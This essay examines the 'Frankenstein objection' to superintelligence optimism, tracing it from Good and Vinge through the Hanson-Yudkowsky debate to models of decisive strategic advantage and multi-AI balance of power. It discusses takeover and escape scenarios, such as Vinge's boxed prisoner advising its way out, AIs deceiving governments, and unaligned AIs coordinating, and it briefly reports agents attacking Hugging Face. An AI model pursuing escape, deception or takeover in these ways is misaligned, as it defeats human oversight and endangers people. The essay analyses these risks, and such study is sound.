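# The Frankenstein objection to optimism about superintelligent AI

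## What the objection says and where it comes from

The Frankenstein objection is that the first superintelligent AI, meaning one that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, might turn against its makers, and that nobody could then undo the mistake. It is a reply to optimists who think such a machine could cure diseases, end scarcity and do centuries of science in a few years, provided its makers get the first one right. "Frankenstein objection" is a descriptive label, and the name used in the literature is the "Frankenstein complex", which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave to a fear he thought unreasonable. The argument's present form comes from twentieth-century mathematicians rather than from Mary Shelley's novel.

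### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip people's powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, explained why the change might come fast. Good (1966, usually dated to 1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called this accelerating feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be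 the last invention people ever needed to make.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people would then have to trust the machine's instructions before they knew how to control it, so its docility would have to come from somewhere else. He had been more explicit in a 1959 lecture at IBM, where he wrote that handing science over to machines might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Gizmodo points out that writers who quote Good's famous paragraph usually drop the condition. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He evidently thought it could be dangerous either to build the machine or to go without it.

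Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the event its usual name, the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took the word from a remark by John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress. He narrowed it to the period after minds greater than human ones appear, when change becomes too fast for people to foresee. He argued for this speed by analogy. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace people roughly as people have outpaced animals.

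Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also allowed that it might never come. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and hardware progress could level off before anything "woke up".

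Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids the work lets another get there first. He also doubted that Good's machine would be docile, because it would be no more a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers and inspecting their results before using them. In response, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the readers would surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free. Three of those years would last the masters about a minute and a half. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result of an escape, though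 he did not think it the most frightening.

The thought experiment is persuasive about speed, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. Much of the later debate is about whether a machine would want to.

### The optimistic case

The best-known optimist is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the historical growth of computing power, predicted the singularity for about 2045, and expected people to merge with their machines and overcome disease and ageing. Critics often object that nothing grows forever. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, answered this objection in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, first posted in 2007. He replied that Kurzweil's forecast contains no infinite quantity, and that Good's argument requires only that minds smarter than human ones are possible.

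Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known pessimist in the field, started out as an optimist of a more impatient kind. In 1996, still a teenager, he wrote an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Sotala retells its central calculation. Suppose that AIs do the research on computer hardware, and that each generation of hardware takes them two years of thinking and doubles their speed. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next one year, then six months, then three. The total is

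2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many generations would fit into those four years. Physics would stop the series long before that, as everyone involved knew. A less obvious weak point is the assumption that each generation needs the same two years of thought. If every new design were twice as hard as the last, the doubled speed would only cancel the doubled difficulty, each generation would take two calendar years, and progress would go on at a steady exponential pace with no explosion at all.

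The young Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, and he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He gave up that assumption within a few years. The Singularity Institute, which he had helped found in 2000 to hasten the singularity, also changed its aim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the new aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

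Company leaders today make much the same optimistic argument that Good made sixty years ago, with the same condition attached. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had begun and that he expected large gains in science and in people's standard of living. He also wrote that developers should first solve the alignment problem, which is to make an AI's aims match what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

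### What happens in Shelley's novel

Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about Victor Frankenstein, a young scientist who discovers how to give life to dead matter. He means well, but he also wants glory. In his lecture *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (2024), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky picks out the passages in which Victor hopes to banish disease and looks forward to the gratitude of a new species. Victor assembles a creature and brings it to life, but when it opens its eyes, he is horrified and runs away.

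The creature has to fend for itself, and it learns to speak and read. The literary scholar Falk (2020) observes in *Artificial Stupidity* that within months it goes from knowing nothing to a cunning that Victor cannot match. People recoil from it wherever it appears. It kills Victor's young brother, then finds Victor and reasons with him. It tells him that misery has made it violent, and that if he makes it a female companion, it will live with her far away from people.

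Victor agrees and sets to work, but he changes his mind before he finishes. He worries that the second creature, who has promised nothing, might refuse to keep the first one's bargain. The pair might also have children who could threaten all of humanity. He tears the unfinished body apart while the first creature watches. In revenge, the creature murders his closest friend and then his bride. Victor pursues it into the Arctic and dies there, and the creature leaves to end its own life.

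Most people know the story from the films, in which an assistant fetches a criminal's brain, the scientist throws a switch, and a monster that was bad from the start goes on a rampage until somebody destroys it. None of that is in the book, where the creature turns violent only after its maker and everyone else has rejected it (some authors conclude from this that people ought to treat their AI systems well). The uprising comes from a later work, Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and wipe out the human race, something Shelley's creature never sets out to do. Clarke (1993) notes in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the play soon became well known in English-speaking countries. It also brought the word "robot" into English.

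Victor's refusal to finish a second creature is the part of the novel closest to the modern objection. He cannot tell in advance what she will want, and if he guesses wrong and the pair multiply, nobody will be able to undo the mistake. He therefore gives up the chance of peace with the first creature, which takes revenge by killing his friend Clerval and his wife, Elizabeth.

### Asimov's safeguards

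Asimov knew this tradition well and disliked it. According to roboticist Robin Murphy's Robohub article *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" in response to Eando Binder's stories about Adam Link, a robot who finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and finally understands why people mistreat him. The term refers to the belief that intelligent robots, whatever they look like, will rise up against their creators. In Asimov's fiction, this belief is a neurosis that good engineering can cure.

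Isaac Asimov argued that engineers would think about the dangers of robots as they always have with other artefacts. Knives have handles so that people can hold them safely, stairs have banisters, wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have valves. He granted that knowledge has risks, but thought retreating from it was a poor response.

Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell as a safeguard for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey people, except where obedience would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself, except where that would break either of the others. Asimov's fictional engineers build the Laws into the circuits of the robot's brain, so that a robot should never think of breaking them. This was the first engineering answer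 to the Frankenstein story, and the Laws became familiar enough that Clarke could examine them as a serious design.

Asimov's own plots show how badly the design worked. Someone tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and it pulls with a robot's strength and wrecks the controls of an experiment. A robot that can read minds concludes that disappointment is a kind of harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In a late novel, the robots realise that "human being" means whatever their designers define it to mean, and that a narrow enough definition would let them kill everyone outside it. Asimov cheerfully admitted that the ambiguity of the Laws kept him supplied with stories. Although fiction cannot show how real robots will behave, it can expose loopholes in a rule, and Clarke catalogued many of them. Vinge added an economic doubt, that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine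 less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

The comparison with knives also has a limit. People improved knife handles after surviving cuts from earlier knives, and knives don't act to remove their handles. Asimov's confidence is reasonable for any machine whose failures people can survive and learn from, and which doesn't act to remove its own safeguards.

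### The four premises

Without the monster, the objection has four premises:

1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. The first one could decide what happens to people.
3. Its aims may conflict with theirs.
4. They could not correct it afterwards.

If all four premises are true, building the first superintelligence could cause a disaster that nobody could reverse. Because the premises are qualified with "could" and "may", they show only that such a disaster is possible. How much this should worry anyone depends on how likely each premise is to be true.

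Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, has made this point against doomsday scenarios in general. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes him as saying that they all need a long chain of contingencies, and that a break anywhere in the chain cancels the apocalypse. The logic is sound. Write *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the probability of each premise, given that the ones before it hold, and the probability of the disaster is

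*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

*P* is about 6 per cent if each probability is 0.5, and about 41 per cent if each is 0.8. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to Shermer that AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That is true but doesn't address his point, because present harms are not the irreversible disaster he doubts.

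There is a better reply to optimists, who already accept the first two of the chain's four steps. Good's last invention and the hopes of Kurzweil and Altman all require a superintelligence that exists and is powerful enough to transform human life. If a machine could end disease and scarcity within a few years, its choices could also decide what happens to people, so these optimists can hardly object that superintelligence is a fantasy or would be too weak to matter. For them, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are close to 1, so the probability of the whole chain is about *p*₃ × *p*₄, which is 25 per cent if each is one half.

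People who are not optimists of this kind can attack the first two premises, and some do. The philosopher Floridi (2016), writing in the *Financial Times*, called Elon Musk's fear of a Terminator-like superintelligence mistaken. He pointed out that even famous programs such as Deep Blue and Watson are versions of the Turing machine, the mathematical model that sets the limits of what a computer can do. But these limits count against premise 1 only if human minds are not subject to them, and that claim is at least as contentious as the premise.

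The standard responses differ in which premise they put in doubt, and so in what their defenders have to show.

| Response | Premise in doubt | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible or very remote | 1 | Some barrier that machines cannot pass |
| Intelligence alone does not bring power, or rival AIs will check one another | 2 | That no single system could get far enough ahead |
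| A machine has no goals of its own | 3 | That an AI can do open-ended work without pursuing anything |
| Makers can give the first AI the right values | 3 | That they can state those values and make them last |
| Good treatment, legal rights or merging with machines will prevent a conflict | 3 | That the AI has interests which these measures would satisfy |
| People will learn from weaker systems first | 4 | That the lessons still apply to a much stronger one |
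| People can confine it or switch it off | 4 | That it would not resist, or could not |
| The benefits justify the risk | None | That the expected gains exceed the expected losses |

Premise 3 could come true without an accident. Yampolskiy stresses that somebody might design a malevolent AI on purpose, and he regards this as the hardest case for sceptics to answer. This is a strong point about AI in general, but it applies to the first superintelligence only if such a person builds it or gains control of it.

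### How early the replies became standard

Most of that table already appears in Sotala's 2007 list of short objections and answers. One objection was that a mere mind would lack humanity's resources. Sotala answered that early humans came to dominate the planet without claws or armour, and that an AI could hack, persuade or cheat its way to what it needed. Some of his readers thought the idea of a hostile AI was anthropomorphic. He agreed, but replied that an indifferent AI would be dangerous enough. Others proposed building AIs purely as advisers. He predicted that firms and countries would give their AIs the power to act, because waiting for human decisions would make them slower than their rivals.

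His evidence was uneven. He cited EURISKO against the hope that AI would develop gradually. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb and designed the fleet that won a wargame tournament. It won again after the organisers changed the rules shortly before the next contest. The program did improve its own methods, but it did so in a game, with Lenat's help, and no intelligence explosion followed.

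Sotala also answered an objection from the other side, that a superintelligence would delete whatever kindness its makers had built in. He wrote that being able to do something does not imply a motive to do it, and gave the example of a parent who could wish away her love for her children, which she did not choose, but has no reason to. He was defending "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose makers design it to be benevolent and to stay so as it improves itself. Sotala has since added a notice to warn readers that the page is out of date and that nobody uses the term any more.

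The vocabulary has become dated faster than the arguments have. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts more than thirty sceptical objections into six groups. Sotala's first readers would have recognised several, such as the claims that AI can be just a tool, that a slow takeoff will leave time to prepare, and that people can always turn AI off. Both surveys are biased. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify the sceptics' arguments by the kind of mistake each one involves, which assumes from the start that the arguments are mistaken.

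### The charge that the fear is only a story

One popular reply explains the fear as a legacy of fiction, usually by invoking "Frankenstein", without disputing any of the four premises. Yampolskiy found "Frankenstein complex", "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies" in the literature among the names that critics give to concern about AI. In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield told the "doomsayers" that they were wrong.

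The investor Marc Andreessen has made the charge at greatest length. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, he traced the fear of AI from the Greek myth of Prometheus through Shelley to the Terminator films, and called the current alarm a moral panic. Later that year he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it urged readers to get past the Prometheus myth, including Frankenstein and the Terminator. His summary of Shelley is closer to the films than to the book, because in it the creation rises up and seeks to destroy "us".

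Even if Andreessen's history is right and people fear AI because they grew up on such stories, the fear could still be correct, since people can believe a true thing for a bad reason. He partly concedes this when he writes that a moral panic may inflate a legitimate concern, and that fire, the gift of Prometheus, really can burn down cities. His main argument is that the fear is a category error. He says AI is mathematics and code that evolution never prepared for a struggle to survive, so it has no goals and will not acquire any. That is a claim about premise 3, and evidence can count for or against it. He also asks what observation would prove the pessimists wrong, which is a fair demand.

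The same standard applies to people who use the story to argue the other side. Skidelsky warns that the god today's technologists hope to build may turn out to be malign, as in *Frankenstein*, and may only pretend to have good intentions. The comparison makes his warning more vivid but doesn't support it. A separate argument does support it, namely that people disagree about morality and therefore have no agreed code to program into a superintelligence. Optimistic predictions also resemble fiction, including many of Asimov's stories about helpful robots, so if resemblance to a story refuted a prediction, it would refute them too.

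The one legitimate use of the history is to question opinion polls as evidence of danger. If films and novels have taught people to fear machines, widespread fear is poor evidence that machines are dangerous, and nobody should rely on polls in this debate.

Falk's complaint is more careful than Andreessen's. He calls the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control "Frankenstein Syndrome", but he accepts that superintelligence is possible. He objects that this fear draws attention away from machines that are powerful and stupid. His main example is GoogLeNet, a program that won an image-recognition contest in 2014. It could sort pictures into a thousand categories with great accuracy, but it could not detect when a picture belonged to none of them, so it would give an absurd answer with full confidence. Falk found it disturbing that related programs help to identify people at airports.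 A classifier from 2014 is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, which are far more general, though newer systems certainly still make confident errors.

Winfield took the complaint about attention further in a second article, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014). He compared the worry to a panic about the misuse of faster-than-light travel, which would distract people from climate change and bioterrorism. The comparison is too favourable to his side, because known physics rules out faster-than-light travel but no known law rules out a machine that thinks better than people do. Falk's version of the complaint doesn't depend on this comparison, and someone who accepts all four premises could still agree with him that the stupid machines get too little attention.

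## Whether the first superintelligence would decide the outcome

Premise 2 is that the first superintelligence could decide what happens to people, whatever other AIs and human governments do about it. This is a stronger claim than that superintelligence will transform human life, as Kurzweil and Altman expect. Electricity transformed human life without giving its first owner control of the world. Premise 2 is true only if a lead in AI can turn into control.

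### From a lead to control

The usual account has four steps. AI speeds up AI research. The leading project benefits first, so it pulls away from the others. Its AI then gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to take control of the world against all opposition. Finally, the AI uses that power to stop anyone else from catching up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the last two steps in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom distinguishes having the advantage from using it. An owner who uses it to become the only real authority on earth creates a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

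An owner may also decline to use a superintelligence to take over the world. For about four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Readers who discussed Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have succeeded. One of them pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to seize full control, partly because people dislike risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, while an AI that cared only about expected results might take it.

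Optimists who want to make the first superintelligence safe need the same four steps. Even if they succeed, one of the other projects still running may produce a second superintelligence that is unsafe. The first can protect people from the second only if it is far enough ahead to stop it. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits Yudkowsky with the term "pivotal act" for an aligned AI halting every competing project on its own authority. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Sebastian Hagen imagined a less intrusive AI that would leave human affairs alone except to sabotage or contain projects that threatened a catastrophe. Such an AI would still have to stay more powerful than everyone it policed.

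The claim that only the first AI has to be safe faces a dilemma. If a lead brings control, an unsafe first AI would have that control too, and its makers would have failed at what pessimists call the first critical try. If it does not, an unsafe first AI is less dangerous, but a safe one is not enough, because all the later ones have to be safe as well. Governments might help a safe AI, though, whereas a hostile one would have to deceive or defeat them. But a safe AI would have to check its own changes carefully, and a reckless rival could skip the checks.

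### What a lead is worth

A lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. If the leader is ahead by a time *L* and capability doubles in a time *d*, the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by a factor of

2^(L/d).

With an eight-week lead, the leading system would be about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as capable as its rival if capability doubles every 16 weeks, but 256 times (2^8) as capable if it doubles every week. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about the length of today's leads can still disagree about premise 2.

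The formula assumes that *d* stays the same, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. Suppose that successive doublings take 16 weeks, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. After 16 weeks the leader has doubled once and is about 1.4 times as capable as a rival on the same path eight weeks behind. After 31 weeks the leader has doubled five times and the rival has not finished its second doubling, so the leader is more than eight times as capable, although the rival is still only eight weeks behind. Bostrom made the general point that a second project may start its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

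The formula also leaves "capability" undefined. The word could mean speed of thought, research output or the power to win a war, and these need not double together. The choice of scale can also produce absurd numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of this score, so each point multiplies it by about 2.7. An eight-point gap, roughly the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, is then a factor of nearly 3,000, yet nobody thinks the newer model is 3,000 times as able to do anything that matters here. The scale cancels out in the paper's own calculation, but it can't be used to measure how close a lead is to a decisive strategic advantage, because that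 depends on the ability to win a conflict, for which nobody has a unit.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky argued about whether capability could ever double so fast inside one project. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky expected sudden growth in one AI, while Hanson expected the growth to spread across a whole economy.

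Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that help it build better tools, and to keep the best ones to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe it of AI. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the public its first look at the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team never came close to dominating anything and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

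Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. If a tool makes 5 per cent of a team's work 50 per cent better, the team improves by 2.5 per cent, which hardly helps it to invent the next tool. If the tool does the same for half of the work, the team improves by 25 per cent, and another round of improvement becomes much more likely. The biggest part of Engelbart's project was his researchers' thinking, which he had no means of upgrading, but an AI that did the thinking itself could upgrade it.

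A leader gains little from improving its own research if most of the progress it uses comes from others. A company that makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses gains half a per cent from a 50 per cent improvement in its own research. Yudkowsky accepted that a group writing better software would still need chips and electricity from others, and he thought a takeover by one project would be more plausible if it could make more of these inputs itself. AI companies in 2026 still buy most of them from outside.

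Hanson also argued from history that each great jump in growth had favoured the first movers less than the one before. At most a few thousand early humans are the ancestors of everyone now alive. When farming spread, invading farmers supplied perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in the places he looked at, and the rest descended from locals who had learned to farm. Western Europe began the Industrial Revolution, but he estimated that its people had multiplied their share of the world's descendants by less than 2.5. Information leaked more easily each time, and economies had come to depend more on one another, so rivals copied the leaders instead of dying out. However, descendants are a strange measure of power. At the height of its empire, Britain had a small fraction of the world's people but ruled about a quarter of them, and Hanson conceded that Europe's gain in income was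 larger than its gain in descendants.

Yudkowsky doubted that improvements would spread between AIs as they do between people. He expected AIs with different designs to store knowledge in incompatible forms, so that learning something afresh would be easier than importing it from another AI. Hanson answered that most technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on a standard, as cars did. Events have favoured Hanson on this point, because most of the leading language models share one basic design, the transformer, and developers quickly copy each other's useful changes. Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality. He thought that an AI with human-like skill in, say, biological research would need a mind that could do many other jobs too, and today's leading models are general. Hanson had also thought it reasonable to expect that people would have to enter knowledge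 by hand until AIs knew enough to learn by reading, but language models learned from raw text without that stage.

None of this settles what happens when AIs do most of the research on AI, which was the case the two men cared about. Sotala's summary of the debate, printed in the same volume, gives an example of how a tiny head start might matter. Suppose that one country is the first to run simulated human brains, and that they think a thousand times faster than people. In an hour they could do about six weeks' research, not a year's as Sotala writes, but a head start of one day would still be worth almost three years of thought. However, the example depends on a sudden jump and on research that consists only of thinking, since experiments would not speed up to match.

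### How long leaders stay ahead

The lead in language models now changes often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 topped the capabilities index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

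Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI earlier measured their average lag behind the best models at three months, or about seven points on the index. For the period since January 2026, it measured four months and eight points. Epoch AI says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Public tests may overstate open models' abilities somewhat, since any developer can tune a model to do well on them.

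These figures fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. No company has turned such a lead into anything like control, and each advantage has so far reached the rest of the industry within months. But the figures have limits that matter for premise 2. The Decoder's median is for single models, and a company whose new model replaces its old one at the top leads for longer than either model does. The index covers only models that Epoch can score, so it would leave out a company that, like UberTool, kept its best system to itself. The importance of a four-month lag also depends on how much can happen in that time, and therefore on whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself.

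### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the most careful attempt so far to answer that question. They ask whether AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate even if nobody added researchers or computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". This could happen through a loop in which better algorithms make an AI more capable, and the more capable AI then helps researchers find even better algorithms.

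Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. In simplified notation, the acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve as effort grows, *e* is how much research effort responds to capability, and *c* is how much capability responds to better algorithms. If the product of *r*, *e* and *c* is 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, growth slows and the explosion fizzles out. The explosion happens only if the product is large enough, although Good thought it would "unquestionably" happen.

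The economists set *r* at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They set *c* at about 6.5, based on the relation between the computing power used to train models and the models' index scores. Nobody has good data on *e*, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

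To estimate the current gain, the economists use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. That is well below 15 per cent, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On this evidence, the loop exists but does not yet sustain itself.

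They expect the return per point to be rising, however, and an average can hide that. If the first eight points had added 3 per cent each and the last eight 15 per cent each, the total would still be almost fourfold, but the loop would already be at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if nothing else changed. That is below their own figure for the present. But research effort has probably grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. So self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but nobody should be confident that it is far away.

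If rapid self-improvement does begin, it may not last. Suppose that training a model needs two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve, and the other process would then limit further progress. Experiments also need chips, however many ideas an AI has, and some improvements may depend on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and think AI is more likely to advance rapidly in programming and mathematics than in everything at once. Such an AI might improve its own code very quickly without becoming much better at running an economy or winning a war.

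A project may also pull ahead less dramatically, through money. A more capable AI earns its owner more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce a more capable AI. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy with historical cases that a project could become dominant without any sudden jump. For instance, a leader could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small technical gaps between companies or countries could grow into large gaps in power, but they do not model a contest between rivals, so this is a reasonable worry rather than a result.

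### Whether a lead would be enough

In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that even a team with a large lead in research would be small compared with the rest of the world. New technologies usually spread, because their inventors earn most by selling or leasing them. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A team with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase, which is less than the factor of 256 in the example of weekly doubling.

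Other readers objected that an AI could control the world without outproducing it, by stealing or by gaining influence over a few armies. Christiano replied that an economically dominant company would be more likely to lose its assets to a government than to seize the government's. He thought the outcome would depend entirely on surprise. An AI might do well against a completely unprepared world, but he did not expect the world to stay unprepared as human-level AI approached.

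The historical example in the discussion was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men twice defeated states of millions. Sceptics pointed out that the Spanish brought diseases to which the locals had no immunity and that many local rebels fought alongside them. Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, answered that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended. He is right that a takeover need not look like a war of machines against people. But a conqueror who needs allies has to keep persuading them, and each ally could notice what is happening.

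Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison supports his claim less than it appears to, because the American nuclear monopoly ended after four years without giving the United States control of the world. It does suggest that the outcome depends on how quickly the leader can act compared with how quickly others can prepare.

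The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned that thought into a simple model. The first power-seeking AI plans an attack on every potential rival, and the second plans a defence. Let *A* be the time the attack takes to prepare, *D* the time the defence takes, and *L* the second AI's lag. The first AI wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the lag is eight weeks and the defence takes one, the leader has nine weeks to act. The philosophers also allow for uncertainty about the lag, the attack time and the defence time. When the defence takes 3 days on average, the leader almost certainly wins if the lag averages 60 days and the attack 6, but its chance is about 0.3 per cent if the lag averages 15 days and the attack 30. The length of the takeoff does not affect the result, because they assume that it is the same for both AIs.

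They suspect that attackers will have the advantage at first, at least in computer systems. If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, and the attack succeeds. With more investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to the defender.

The weak point of the model is its definition of an attack as an action that permanently disempowers anyone who has not prepared a defence. Someone who doubts premise 2 doubts that an AI could take any such action. People also already have some defences, such as armies, backups and machines with no internet connection, and they did not need a second AI to build them. The model establishes only that if such an attack is possible and quick to prepare, an ordinary commercial lead of a few weeks could be long enough for one.

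### Whether several AIs would check one another

If no AI gets that far ahead, several superintelligences will coexist, and many people hope that they would restrain one another as great powers sometimes do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described one such arrangement in a 2007 talk, which a reader transcribed in the discussion under Grace's summary. In it, AIs and people would live under a common constitution. People would be too slow to police the AIs, but AIs could police one another, because each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law.

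Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support the hope with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to join a coalition, as small countries do. The philosophers tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer than one.

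How much safer several AIs would be than one depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The probability that at least three are aligned is only about 7 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent chance with a single AI. Among a hundred AIs, some would almost certainly be aligned, but usually only about ten, so people would still depend on a small minority to hold off the rest.

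The calculation also assumes that the AIs' chances are independent, which they probably would not be. Developers train their models on much of the same text, correct them by similar methods, and copy what seems to work. A flaw in the usual method could therefore teach all ten AIs the wrong aims. If the ten were copies of one model, their chances would hardly be separate at all. The table compares ten independent AIs with ten that all turn out the same way, and with a mixture in which these two cases are equally likely.

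| Aligned AIs needed | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs with one shared fate | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% | 38% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% | 18% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% | 9% |

Shared methods therefore remove most of the benefit of having one good AI among ten. They help slightly if people need three good ones, because a method that works would work for everyone. In the extreme case, a balance of power among ten AIs is exactly as safe as a single AI.

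Coordination is a separate problem that would remain even if each AI's alignment were independent of the others'. Nine unaligned AIs could act together against the tenth without sharing a goal, as long as they preferred dividing the spoils to fighting each other. OpenAI's agents coordinated when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, although agents from one developer can coordinate more easily than rivals from several. People might fare no better if the AIs failed to agree, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

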